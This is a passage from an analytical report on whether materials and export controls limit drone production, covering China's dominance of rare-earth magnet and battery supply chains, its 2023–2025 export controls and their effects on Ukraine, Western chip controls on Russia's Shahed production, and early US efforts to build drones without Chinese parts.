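If drones need so little of the world's supply, the argument that materials limit how many can be fielded must depend on who controls that supply. The table shows China's share of each step in the supply chain. The rare-earth figures are for 2024 and come from the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront of the energy*. The battery figures come from CSIS, Benchmark Mineral Intelligence and the IEA.

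| Processing step | China's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Mining of rare earths for magnets | 60% |
| Refining of those rare earths | 91% |
| Sintered magnets | 94% |
| Lithium processing | About two-thirds |
| Graphite for batteries | Over 70% to about 90% |
| Lithium iron phosphate cathodes | Nearly all |
| Finished lithium-ion cells | Over 80% |

China's share of rare earth production rises at each stage from mine to magnet. In 2005 it made only about half of the world's sintered magnets. Other countries can mine more ore without getting more magnets, because the stage with the least capacity limits magnet output, just as the scarcest part limits drone output.

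Planned projects outside China have the same imbalance. The IEA expects that by 2035 mines there could produce more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year if all the announced projects go ahead. Refineries could process less than 40,000 tonnes, and factories that turn refined rare earths into metals, alloys and magnets could process only about 18,000, so funding another mine would not increase magnet production. The 105 tonnes of rare earths in 7 million drones would be 0.6 percent of that 18,000.

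Some inputs are needed only in tiny quantities. Many drone motors use magnets containing a few percent of dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths that help magnets stay strong when hot. If the magnets contained 3 percent, 7 million drones would need about 10 tonnes of these metals, which would fit on one lorry. In early 2026 the metals cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA.

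Manufacturers can use less dysprosium or terbium with a treatment called grain boundary diffusion, which concentrates these elements around the edges of the magnet's crystals. The IEA found that only one company outside China supplies the equipment, at a reported price more than ten times that in China. A magnet factory in Europe could wait years for a machine even if it had enough ore, money and customers.

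A disposable drone's motor that runs for 15 minutes has less time to overheat than a car's, so designers might accept magnets without dysprosium or terbium, even if that meant losing some power or reliability. None of these researchers has tested how well this would work for FPV drones.

Drone makers are also at a disadvantage because their orders are small. At 50 grams per drone, a Ukrainian company that makes 1,600 FPV drones a month needs slightly less than a tonne of magnets a year. A factory making 200,000 electric cars a year needs about 400 tonnes. A magnet maker outside China with room for only one new customer will prefer the car company, which can sign a long contract for one standard shape. MP Materials describes drone orders as small, specialised and hard to serve. In July 2026 it began combining the future needs of several drone and motor makers so that they could reserve space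 together in a Texas factory. That factory is due to start commissioning in 2028 and, according to S&P Global, should raise the company's capacity to about 10,000 tonnes a year. That is nearly 30 times what 7 million drones need.

Whether a processing monopoly limits output therefore depends on whom its owner is willing to sell to. In May 2025, after new controls, Chinese magnet exports fell to their lowest level of the year, 1,239 tonnes, according to S&P Global. That is still 3.5 times what 7 million drones need in a year. If drone makers had run short, the cause would have been China's choice of customers rather than the total supply.

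China's graphite controls support the same point. They took effect in 2023, and Ukrainian drone output nearly tripled the following year, so the CSIS warning about assembly stopping within weeks does not apply to every restriction. When officials continue to grant licences, the controls cause delay and paperwork. A complete cut-off would do far more damage, most of it outside the drone industry. The IEA estimates that a full halt in trade in battery-grade graphite would put more than $300 billion a year of production outside China at risk. That risk gives other industries a strong reason to build alternatives, but a halt would also leave drone makers competing with them for whatever graphite was left.

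Stockpiles are the cheapest protection, partly because the tonnage needed is small. The CSIS paper recommends modest reserves of magnets and other materials. At an assumed price of $80 a kilogram, a year's supply of magnets for 7 million drones would cost $28 million, less than 1 percent of the $3.5 billion cost of the drones at $500 each.

Finished magnets are risky to store because each fits a particular motor, and Ukraine approves hundreds of new drone models a year. A reserve of motors in a few common sizes would be more useful, since many designs share them, but it would cost more and builders would have to keep using those sizes. A reserve of magnet alloy would be the most flexible but the least helpful in an emergency, because the country would still need a factory to turn it into magnets.

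## What happened when China restricted supplies

Since the summer of 2023, China has tightened its controls on exports of drones, drone parts, magnets and the metals used in thermal cameras, and has cut off battery supplies to one American drone maker. Over the same period Ukraine, which depended heavily on Chinese parts, raised its yearly output from 800,000 drones to more than 4 million. Each restriction affected the supply of particular goods from a known date, so researchers can look for changes in prices, delivery times and output afterwards. These changes are hard to attribute to the restrictions alone, because Ukraine's drone budget was growing at the same time and buyers soon found other supply routes.

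The table lists the general rules. Dual-use goods are those with both civilian and military uses.

| Date | What China did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Announced licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| September 2023 | Required licences for some drone engines, radio equipment and consumer drones | Revised in 2024 |
| September 2024 | Changed the rules on thermal cameras, added precise motion sensors, banned exports of civilian drones for military use | In force |
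| December 2024 | Banned dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| December 2024 | Stopped approving most gallium and germanium sales to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths and some magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Added more rare earths, foreign goods containing them, and some lithium batteries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

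### Controls on drones and their parts

China widened its controls on drone equipment on 1 September 2023. Exporters needed licences for some special engines and radio equipment and, for two years, some consumer drones, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry clarifies UAV export controls* (2023). The ministry said the rules did not target any country. Earlier that summer, the government had announced licensing requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). Many thermal camera lenses contain germanium.

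A year later China lifted the temporary controls on consumer drones and banned the export of any civilian drone for military purposes, even models not on any control list. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024) also reports that the ministry revised the standards for thermal cameras and aiming lasers and began controlling exports of high-precision inertial sensors, which track an aircraft's movement without satellite navigation. Drones that fly or search for targets without a pilot need these parts more than ordinary FPV drones do.

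A ban on military use depends on what the exporter knows or declares. A customs officer in Shenzhen cannot tell whether a crate of quadcopters addressed to a Polish distributor is for civilian or military use. The parts Xinhua names are also specialised, and do not include the small motors, daytime cameras and ordinary battery cells that make up much of the cost of an FPV drone.

### Price, delay and output in Ukraine

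Chinese parts still reached Ukraine despite the controls, but Kullab found that the controls caused delays, raised costs and pushed Ukrainian companies towards intermediaries in third countries. The intermediaries' surcharge seems to have been small. Vyriy's founder estimated it at 1 or 2 percent.

The largest reported price rise came within a few months of the new controls. Tollast cites reports that drone component prices had tripled by early 2024. Both armies were bidding for the same parts, so the controls probably caused only some of the rise. The rise also can't have been both lasting and general. If parts that tripled in price had made up half the cost of a $400 drone, the drone would have cost $800, and a fixed budget would have bought half as many. But Ukraine nearly tripled its output that year, and Tollast also describes a flood of Chinese components that brought some FPV drones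 below $500.

Longer delivery times reduce a factory's output only once. If every shipment starts to take four weeks longer, the factory goes without new parts for four weeks, then receives the same number each month as before. It can avoid the gap by holding more stock. At 7 million drones a year, four weeks of production is about 540,000 drones, so if each contains $250 of imported parts, the extra stock would cost about $135 million. Ukrainian companies with short contracts and no advance payments would struggle to find that money, but it is small compared with the state's drone budget.

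Delays may harm the quality of drones more than their number. The analyst Artur Savchii told Kullab that Ukrainian makers can redesign locally made parts in days, but that the same change can take months with foreign suppliers. An army could therefore receive all the drones it ordered after the enemy has learned to jam their radios.

The growth of Ukrainian drone output in 2024 and 2025 rules out a large effect of China's controls on the number built, but not a moderate one. Many factories were short of orders, so the supply of parts was probably not what limited production, but the controls could still have reduced output by raising prices. If the controls made each drone 10 percent more expensive, Ukraine could have built about 400,000 more drones in 2025 without them. A loss of that size would not be detectable in yearly totals that are uncertain by perhaps a quarter.

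### Russia's better access

The ban on military use formally applies to both Russia and Ukraine, but Russia already had better access to Chinese drones before China widened its controls in 2023. Direct drone shipments from China to Russia in the first half of 2023 were worth $14.5 million, 72 times the value of Ukraine's direct purchases, according to a New York Times report that Tollast cites. He also cites reports that Chinese companies limited sales to Ukraine under pressure from the authorities.

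The ratio of 72 counts only direct purchases from China, so it exaggerates the difference in what the two armies received. It implies that Ukraine bought only about $200,000 worth of drones directly in those six months, enough for about 40 of DJI's Mavic 3T quadcopters, which cost around $5,000 each in 2022. Yet in October 2023 Denys Shmyhal, then prime minister, claimed that Ukraine was buying 60 percent of everything DJI made. Even if he exaggerated greatly, most of Ukraine's Chinese drones must have come through other countries. Russia used resellers too, including one in the United Arab Emirates that the US Treasury sanctioned in April 2023, but the figures show that it could also buy openly from China.

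Ukrainians also reported losing Chinese goods to higher Russian bids. A Ukrainian drone specialist told Tollast that in late 2022 someone intercepted a purchase of Chinese drones on its way through a third country, and the Ukrainians then lost a bidding war to Russian buyers. Later, Ukrainians trying to buy Chinese fibre-optic cable said Russians had outbid them after the seller accepted their offer. Zelensky described China to Kullab as slightly on Russia's side, and said that "for a country as large as China, 'slightly' means a lot".

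Ukraine still receives enough parts to build millions of drones. Experts told Kullab that Russia depends on China even more than Ukraine does, partly because Western sanctions close other markets to it, though it has little reason to fear that Beijing will favour Ukraine. In practice, the Chinese rules have mainly hurt Ukraine, although a forecaster who read only their text would expect them to affect both armies equally.

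### Skydio's batteries

China took its most abrupt action against the American drone maker Skydio, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. It sanctioned Skydio in October 2024, and the company lost its Chinese battery supplier. At the end of that month, Skydio told customers that it would ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. Tollast dates the withholding of batteries to December 2024 and treats it as an attempt by the Chinese state to exploit its dominance of the industry.

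The company could keep delivering drones during the shortage, but each was less useful. A reconnaissance team normally swaps in a fresh battery and flies again while the empty one charges. With only one battery, the drone must stay on the ground during charging. A count of drones made or delivered would not have reflected most of this loss.

The case also suggests a lead time of about six months for replacing a restricted part. Batteries are one of the easier parts to buy outside China, but Skydio needed a pack that fitted its own aircraft. A Ukrainian workshop that solders packs together from standard cells could probably switch suppliers faster. Replacing magnets or thermal sensors would probably take any company longer.

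### The magnet slump of 2025

On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. *Announcement No.18 of 2025*, from China's Ministry of Commerce, covers magnets only if they contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium. Neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in drone magnets, are not among the seven, so a neodymium magnet without terbium or dysprosium needs no licence.

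Exports of all rare-earth magnets fell anyway. The table uses Chinese customs figures and compares each month's exports with the 2024 monthly average of about 4,800 tonnes.

| Month in 2025 | Magnet exports, tonnes | Share of 2024 average |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 2,600 | 54% |
| May | About 1,200 | 26% |
| June | About 3,200 | 66% |
| July | About 5,600 | 115% |
| August | About 6,100 | 127% |

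The wording of the announcement helps explain such a steep fall. It took effect the day the ministry issued it, so exporters had no time to apply for licences in advance. Exporters also have to state whether their goods are on the list, and if customs officers doubt the answer, they hold the shipment while they ask questions. This means that even magnets that needed no licence could be delayed at the port.

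Between April and June, buyers abroad received about 7,400 fewer tonnes of magnets than in an average quarter of 2024. That shortfall is 21 times the 350 tonnes that 7 million drones would need in a year. By August exports were well above the 2024 average, probably in part because customers were rebuilding their stocks. Tollast notes that European car makers, which had far more to lose than drone makers, had begun to stockpile.

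No monthly figures show how the slump affected drone production, and yearly totals are too coarse to reveal it. If Ukrainian output had halved for three months, the country would have lost an eighth of its annual production, or about half a million drones, and 2025 would still have been a record year. Motors already in warehouses would have masked the effect of a short interruption, as would the 1,200 tonnes of magnets that China exported even in the worst month. The episode is better evidence of how fast China can cut exports than of how a long cut would affect drone production.

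Some effects lasted after the tonnage recovered. The licences are still in force, and in early 2026 dysprosium and terbium were still far more expensive in Europe than in China. The higher price matters little to drone makers, who need only a gram or two per drone, but it matters to anyone trying to build a magnet factory outside China.

### Controls that China suspended

In October 2025 China announced much wider export controls. According to the American law firm Pillsbury, they added five more rare earths, equipment and know-how for making magnets, and materials for lithium batteries. They also included China's first attempt to apply its export control law to goods made abroad. A foreign product would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value.

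That threshold is low enough to cover drone motors. The Chinese price is about $70, probably for a set of four, and 0.1 percent of that is seven cents. If the magnets in the set weigh 50 grams in total and are 3 percent dysprosium, they contain 1.5 grams of it, worth about 30 cents at an assumed $200 a kilogram. A Polish or Ukrainian company that assembled such motors from Chinese magnets would have needed Beijing's permission to export them.

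The battery rules were narrower. Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies* gives a threshold of 300 watt-hours per kilogram for finished cells. The cylindrical cells common in small drones usually store less than that, so the rules probably would not have covered them. However, the package also covered cathode and graphite materials that cell makers in other countries buy from China.

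Hardly any of the October package took effect. China suspended all of it on 7 November 2025, after trade talks with the United States and the day before the battery rules were due to start. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reported that China extended the suspension by two months in November 2026. The package therefore provides almost no evidence about how drone makers cope with controls on batteries or on foreign-made motors.

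From December 2024 until November 2025, China generally refused to license sales of gallium and germanium to the United States. One of Tollast's interviewees had spoken to a North American maker of thermal cameras that was having major trouble getting germanium. Nobody has published how many fewer cameras the industry made as a result.

Xinhua reports in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) that the suspension now ends on 27 January 2027. The separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The suspension therefore helps makers of civilian cameras more than those that supply the armed forces.

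Both pauses now run for two months at a time, and Skydio needed about six months to replace a battery supplier, so a company that waits for a pause to end before seeking another source will be too late. Buyers who understand this will stockpile during the pauses, so high Chinese exports in late 2026 may partly reflect fear of new controls.

### The European waiver

In 2026 the European Union had to decide whether Ukraine could spend European money on Chinese parts. The Union is lending Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, including €60 billion for defence. The loan's rules normally limit parts from outside the Union, Ukraine and a few associated countries to 35 percent of a product's value. A typical FPV drone would have trouble meeting that limit, because its Chinese motors and controllers cost about $140, or 28 percent of a $500 drone, and imported battery cells or a camera would raise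 that share.

The rules allow an exception when neither Ukrainian nor European industry can deliver what Ukraine urgently needs in the required quantity and time. Ukraine asked for one on 12 March, and the European Commission granted it on 1 April (*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) …/… of 1.4.2026*, 2026). It covers a first tranche of around €6 billion for drones, of which the Commission paid out €3.9 billion on 30 June.

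The decision does not name China, but an unnamed official said in Ukrinform's *First tranche of European defense loan for Ukraine to total EUR 6B* that the exemption concerned drone components made there. Babel's *Ukraine will be able to buy Chinese components for drones*, citing the Financial Times, also reports that the parts are Chinese and that Europe cannot supply enough of them. On 16 July the Commission approved another exception in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1793* (2026), this time naming neither the products nor the countries that make the parts.

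The waiver is good evidence of dependence, although outsiders cannot check the case. The list of products is secret, and the information behind the waiver came from Ukraine, which wanted the widest possible choice of suppliers. But the Commission had reasons to refuse, because member states want the loan to support European factories. Euronews' *France wants to limit Ukraine's non-European procurement with EU money* (2026) reported that in August France was seeking tighter limits on Ukraine's purchases outside Europe. The Commission still accepted within three weeks that no adequate substitute was available.

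Without the waiver, an EU rule would have limited how many drones this money could buy, even though Chinese factories were still willing to sell. Signing the waiver removed that limit but did not settle everything else. More than half of the €28.3 billion that the Union set aside for Ukrainian defence in 2026 was still unused in October, if the Kyiv Independent's figure of €15.4 billion refers to the same fund.

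### A full cut-off

The evidence so far suggests that Chinese controls do not limit how many drones Ukraine can build. China tightened its rules in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Ukrainian output rose every year. Intermediaries supplied parts for a small surcharge, and Ukrainian companies learned to make frames, radios and some motors. Magnet supplies fell most sharply, but the slump lasted only a few months.

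China has never fully cut off drone parts, so Ukraine's success in getting around partial controls is weak evidence that it could cope with a complete one. Chinese officials kept granting licences, left ordinary motors and battery cells off the control lists, suspended the broadest rules before most of them took effect, and aimed the outright bans at American buyers. A Polish distributor can resell Chinese motors to Ukraine only while Chinese factories sell motors to Poland.

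The effect of a cutoff would depend largely on whom China refused to supply. If it refused to sell only to Ukraine, parts would keep arriving through other countries unless Chinese officials policed every reseller, which they have not done so far. If it stopped selling to everyone, resellers could not help, but China would lose a large export trade, and carmakers and electronics companies around the world would join the search for substitutes. The October rule on foreign-made goods was a middle course that would have let China keep selling magnets while deciding who could receive the motors made from them. The rule was suspended, which removed the best chance to see whether China could enforce it.

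Yakovenko, whose company TAF is one of Ukraine's largest drone makers, told Kullab that replacing every Chinese part with a Western one could make drones up to 60 percent more expensive and reduce output by roughly the same proportion. With a fixed budget, a 60 percent rise in cost would reduce the number of drones by only 37.5 percent, so an output loss of 60 percent implies that makers would also be unable to get enough parts.

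His figure would leave Ukraine making 2.8 million of the 7 million drones it aims to make a year, which is still more than it made in 2024. Stocks of parts would reduce the loss in the first year. If factories held two months of parts and output then fell to 40 percent of its former rate, Ukraine would make about 3.5 million drones in the twelve months after the cut-off. Units would run short sooner than the yearly total suggests, because they use up drones almost as fast as they receive them.

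The estimate could be too high or too low. Yakovenko runs a company that buys Chinese parts, and he was warning against a switch he considers unworkable. He was describing a move to Western suppliers who have parts to sell, but in a worldwide cut-off those suppliers would face orders from every industry at once. Thermal sensors would run short long before frames or radios. Taganskyi, the Ukrainian camera executive, told Kullab that if China stopped supplying his industry, "we are blinded".

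A war over Taiwan is the most obvious situation in which China might accept the cost of a worldwide cut-off. Its own army would also want the parts. According to a report that Tollast cites, China has ordered one million small drones for delivery by 2026. The United States, Taiwan and other countries that would need drones most would lose their largest source of components when their demand was highest, and they have much less experience than Ukraine in building drones in large numbers.

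Past events offer little evidence about how likely a full cut-off is. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has not happened yet by adding one to the number of times it has occurred, adding two to the number of years observed, and dividing the first by the second. Five calendar years of war without a full cut-off, from 2022 to 2026, give a one in seven chance, or about 14 percent, for the next year. Most of that figure comes from the formula's starting assumption, so knowledge of Chinese politics should raise or lower it substantially. Forecasters would do better to estimate output separately with and without a cut-off than to reduce a single forecast by a few percent, because the two cases could differ by millions of drones a year.

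## Western electronics controls on Russia

Russia has faced much broader and more sudden restrictions than Ukraine. After the invasion of February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners banned exports of goods that had made up 36 percent of Russia's pre-war imports by value, according to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025). Electronics were a main target because Russian missiles and drones contain many foreign chips.

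Russia's output of long-range drones has grown sharply despite the controls. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* dates the first delivery of Iranian Shaheds to August 2022, and by 2024 Russia was building Gerans at Alabuga. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) cites an estimate that Alabuga built at least 4,700 between January and August 2024, or about 590 a month. The more recent figure of over 5,500 a month is nine times as high. The controls may still have slowed this growth, raised the cost of each drone or forced Russia to use worse electronics.

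### What the controls cover

Thirty-nine countries coordinate their controls, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The controls focus on the Common High Priority List, which contains the 50 customs categories that matter most to Russian weapons. The top tier covers integrated circuits, which Russia largely cannot make itself. Lower tiers cover radio and navigation equipment, cameras, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. The EU also restricts 30 categories of economically critical goods and a long list of dual-use products (Ito, 2026, *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*).

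American rules also cover some goods made abroad. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, a product made in another country can need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory that depends on them. Chip plants around the world use American design software and machinery, so the rule can cover a chip that has never been in the United States. EU controls also apply abroad, but only when an EU company or person takes part in the sale.

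Export controls with global reach still have to be enforced. Many of the chips in Russian drones are ordinary parts also used in household appliances, and American law lets companies export some of them without a licence unless the buyer, destination or use is a concern. The exporter therefore has to find out who will end up with a part worth a few dollars. When investigators asked manufacturers about chips found in wreckage, many replied that no export control had applied when they sold them.

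Since December 2023 the United States has also been able to punish foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry. India's reported exports to Russia in one tier of the priority list, which includes electronic components and cameras, reached $137 million in August 2024, up from at most about $10 million a month in 2023. They fell to $7 million in September, after a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks in July, according to Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*. The threat seems to have reduced India's exports, though Russia's total supply may not have fallen as much.

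### How far imports fell

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers rely on other countries' reported exports or on Russian customs records obtained by outsiders, which are incomplete after 2023.

Egorov and colleagues matched the customs records, which run to December 2023, with the bans of 35 countries. They compared imports of each banned product from the country that banned it with imports that remained legal, before and after the invasion. This method, known as difference-in-differences, separates the effect of a ban from wartime changes that affected all trade. Banned imports fell by 62 percent relative to the others, an estimate they later lowered to 55 percent.

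Much of this trade was rerouted. Russia's imports of the same products from friendly countries rose by about 150 percent, and nearly all of the increase was in goods made elsewhere, mostly in the countries that had imposed the bans. After rerouting and substitution, Russia's total imports of the restricted products were 27 percent lower than they would have been without the bans.

Egorov and colleagues, however, found no significant fall in imports of the components that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified as critical to weapons. The value of these components rose relative to other imports, and rose more than their weight did, which suggests higher prices. An earlier version of the study shows that Russia still spent less on them than in 2021. The bans may therefore have had little effect on these components, even though total imports were lower.

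Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, tracked goods by trademark in similar customs records, which helps because factories in China make many Western-brand goods. Direct trade in Western brands fell by about 70 percent. For industrial and dual-use goods, trade through intermediaries replaced about a fifth of the loss, and switching to brands from neutral countries replaced another 23 to 40 percent. The remaining 40 to 57 percent had not been replaced by the end of 2023.

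Two studies of exports reported by other countries disagree about how far Russia's total imports of controlled goods fell. The July 2026 edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026) found that Russia's imports of the 50 priority categories had fallen by more than half in value for an extended period. China now supplies about 75 percent of them, up from 25 to 30 percent before the war. Ito found that the controls cut EU exports of restricted goods to Russia by 73 percent, and of priority goods by 93 percent, but that countries friendly to Russia offset about half of the EU's decline in 2022 and almost all of it in 2023.

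Ito's offsets compare each year with the one before, so the 2023 figure may not mean that Russia recovered what it had lost in 2022. The estimated fall of more than half is probably too large, because governments have reasons to hide sales to Russia, and Risinger and colleagues say their data undercount them. The priority categories are also broad. One covers ordinary network equipment, so a fall in purchases by Russian telephone companies would reduce the total without affecting drone production.

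### The price mark-up

The controls made Chinese goods more expensive for Russia, but estimates of the mark-up vary widely. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) compares the prices of restricted and unrestricted goods before and after the invasion. The Moscow Times (*China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, 2025) and Ukrinform (*China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*) report its main figures. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated the mark-up differently, as did Chupilkin and colleagues.

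| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese prices for priority goods, Russia against China's other customers, 2025 | About 300% higher for Russia |
| Prices from all suppliers of priority goods, Russia against the world average | Under 50% higher for most of the war |
| Rise in Chinese prices for controlled goods, 2021 to 2024 | 87% for Russia, 9% for other buyers |
| Rise in prices from 14 countries, 2021 to 2024 | 75% for controlled goods, none for others |
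| Western brands against neutral brands of the same product, after the invasion | About 25% more for Western brands |

A mark-up of 300 percent means that Russia pays four times the normal price. In 2021, Russia was already paying China more than other customers did, perhaps because it bought better models or smaller quantities, so the controls did not cause the whole gap. The overall mark-up is much smaller because it uses average world prices, and Chinese goods often cost less than the world average. It had also fallen in the most recent months, for reasons that Risinger and Hilgenstock could not yet explain.

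Price rises can hide a fall in supply when imports are measured by value. Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 percent fewer, so the average price doubled. By contrast, Egorov and colleagues found that, up to the end of 2023, prices per kilogram rose no faster for restricted goods than for other goods. They suggest that Russian buyers may have switched to cheaper or lower-quality versions.

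### Chips from the wreckage

Trade data record goods that cross borders, but they don't identify which ones end up in weapons. Investigators who take apart downed drones and missiles can read the maker's name on each chip and often its date of manufacture.

Hayes reports that Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, has documented more than 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine. In a sample of 3,211 parts from Russian weapons, Russian companies had made 36 percent of the missile parts but only 7 percent of the drone parts. The organisation also examined nearly 2,000 parts from 20 Shahed-type drones recovered between 2022 and 2024. It could identify the maker of more than 1,400, and all but 15 were foreign.

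These samples are not random, because investigators see only the wreckage they can reach and crashes destroy some parts. Brand names can also mislead, since some chips are counterfeit. Manufacturing dates are stronger evidence. One Shahed recovered in April 2023 contained a Chinese-made part from January of that year. DroneXL (2026) reported in January that the Geran-5, a newer jet-powered drone, contained an American-brand component made in September 2025. Parts like these were made too late to have come from the extra chips Russia bought just before the invasion.

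In December 2023, a Ukrainian government database listed 2,453 foreign parts, of which 1,816 were American and 87 Chinese, according to The Kyiv Independent. By March 2026, the database run by Ukrainian military intelligence listed 5,534 parts from 190 weapons, DroneXL reported. Old entries stay in such databases, so the overall mix of parts changes slowly even if new drones use very different ones.

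*Ukraine war* (Oshuev and Berdnyk, 2026) reports that American parts made up as much as 80 percent of some Shahed models in 2023, whereas up to 60 percent of the parts in new drones now come from China. It cites a representative of the intelligence service who spoke to the German broadcaster DW. Both figures are maximums, and they may describe different models.

Reports on individual drone models show an uneven shift toward Chinese parts. About half of the 45 foreign parts in the Geran-3 were American and eight were Chinese, according to the Ukrainian news outlet NV. Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* reports that most of the identified parts in the Geran-4 were Chinese. UNITED24 Media (2026) compared a drone recovered in February 2025 with one from 2026 and found Chinese replacements mainly among the simpler parts.

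Russia may be replacing foreign chips in its missiles with its own. In one Kh-69 cruise missile from August 2024, Russian companies had made 29 percent of the parts dated 2021 and 90 percent of those dated 2023. These figures may exaggerate the shift, because foreign chips take longer to reach Russian factories and the newest parts in any missile are therefore more likely to be Russian.

Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, gave The Kyiv Independent (2026) a rough estimate that Russia received 2.2 million foreign electronic components in 2025. That looks too low, because Russia launched more than 32,000 Shahed-type drones that year, according to The Kyiv Independent, and the 20 drones in the British sample had about 100 documented parts each. At that rate, the launches would have used about 3.2 million parts, not counting missiles or drones in storage. Vlasiuk may have been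 counting only the more advanced chips.

Even a few million parts would be a tiny share of world production. Each Geran contains 8 to 12 transistors from German companies, mostly Infineon. Russia's reported goal of 40,000 Geran-2s a year would need at most 480,000 of these transistors, or one in every 62,500 of the roughly 30 billion chips Infineon makes each year. At that scale, it is hard for the company to notice where they go.

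### Fewer, dearer or weaker weapons

The available figures show no pause in the growth of Alabuga's output when the supply of controlled parts tightened, which suggests that chips were not the main limit on production. However, the figures are too sparse to rule out a short pause. Controls on Western electronics should matter even less for the millions of FPV drones that Russia reportedly plans to make, because most of their parts are Chinese. Tollast describes a growing flow of drone components from China to Russia.

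The controls may have reduced production elsewhere in the arms industry. Egorov and colleagues found that Russian companies that had imported goods covered by later bans lost about 14 percent of their revenue compared with similar companies. Companies with military contracts did about as badly. Revenue is only an indirect measure of weapons output, and the state may have protected the most important factories while their suppliers suffered.

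Higher prices probably reduced the number of drones Russia could afford. If the electronics in a $70,000 Geran would cost $5,000 at normal prices, a 50 percent mark-up raises their cost to $7,500, and removing the mark-up would let the same budget buy about 4 percent more drones. A 300 percent mark-up raises their cost to $20,000, and removing it would let the budget buy 27 percent more. If money limited output, Russia could have launched between 1,200 and 8,700 more Shahed-type drones in 2025 at normal prices. The $5,000 is a guess, and the 8,700 figure assumes that China's mark-up applied to every part.

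There is less evidence that the electronics got worse. Ukrainian intelligence officials told DW that Russian makers were in no hurry to replace German transistors with Chinese ones they considered inferior. But Chinese parts are not always worse. In 2025 Russia began fitting the Geran-2 with new antennas that resist jamming, and Ukrinform's *Russia replacing American components in Shahed drones with Chinese ones* reports that one type contained only two American chips. Measuring any loss of quality would require comparing failure rates or accuracy between batches with different parts, which none of these studies does.

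The powerful computers that autonomous weapons need are the most plausible exception. Integrated circuits were among the goods that Russia found hardest to replace. Before the war it bought about $20 million of them a month from the Netherlands alone, and Risinger and colleagues found that its new main supplier hardly made up for the loss. Russia could still get some advanced chips. Like the V2U, a Geran-2 shot down in June 2025 carried an American AI chip, DroneXL reports. These finds don't show how many such computers Russia has.

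The mark-up would matter much more for cheap drones. If a computer that normally costs $500 cost Russia $2,000, the extra $1,500 would add about 2 percent to the price of a $70,000 Geran. For a basic $300 Molniya, the same computer would cost nearly seven times as much as the drone. Controls could therefore delay cheap weapons that find their own targets while barely affecting expensive ones. The delay would end if target-finding software ran well enough on inexpensive Chinese boards, as terminal guidance software already does.

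### Did the controls fail?

Critics of the controls can point out that Russian drone output rose year after year and that chips reached Russian factories within months of manufacture. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found that non-sanctioning countries had fully replaced the supply of two-thirds of the strategic products Russia used to buy from sanctioning countries. Hayes concludes that the controls mainly moved Russian buyers to other markets.

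Defenders of the controls reply that Russian output would have been higher without them. Korhonen and Simola read the price rises as strong evidence that the bans limited Russia's access. War production also increased Russia's need for these goods, so even constant imports could have meant a shortage. Simola (2026) argues in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* that sanctions have raised Russia's costs but cannot replace financial and material support for Ukraine. Ribakova (2025) told a US congressional commission that Russia would lack the technology it needs on the battlefield without China's help in evading sanctions. If so, the controls are strong enough to make Russia depend on China, whose help determines how much they limit Russian output.

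Critics of the controls are more persuasive about the number of long-range drones, and defenders are more persuasive about their cost. Neither side has measured what Russia would have built without controls. Ukraine is a crude comparison because it can buy Western chips legally. Its manufacturer Fire Point reportedly builds about as many long-range drones as Russia's Alabuga factory. That suggests chip controls did not leave Russia far behind, but the two countries have different budgets and designs, and both factories are under threat of attack.

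A better test would apply the difference-in-differences method to weapons output instead of imports. Researchers would need monthly output for several Russian weapons and a list of the controlled parts in each. If output slowed after enforcement tightened for the weapons most dependent on those parts, but not for artillery shells and other simple weapons, the controls probably caused the difference.

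The office of the President of Ukraine says that a Dutch company's components disappeared from Shahed drones after Ukraine worked with manufacturers and foreign law enforcement. Investigators could date the last drone with those parts and the first without them, then check whether output fell in between. Nightly launch counts would be a poor substitute for factory records, because Russia can launch drones from stock while production is falling.

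## The US attempt to buy drones at scale without Chinese parts

The United States is trying to buy attack drones in far larger numbers than ever before, and it has chosen to do so without Chinese parts, unlike Russia, which other governments cut off from Western electronics. Because US factories are safe from missiles and the country has plenty of money and can still buy parts from allies, its results are the best available evidence of how fast a rich country can expand drone production without the cheapest suppliers.

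American output was small to begin with. In mid-2025, three leading makers together produced about 48,000 small drones a year, while Ukraine was making more than 4 million. Even the American figure may be too high. *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions* (Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert, 2025) puts the maximum output of the largest company on the Pentagon's list of approved drones at 4,000 a month, which is also 48,000 a year. Either the other two companies made almost nothing, or the combined figure is really one company's capacity.

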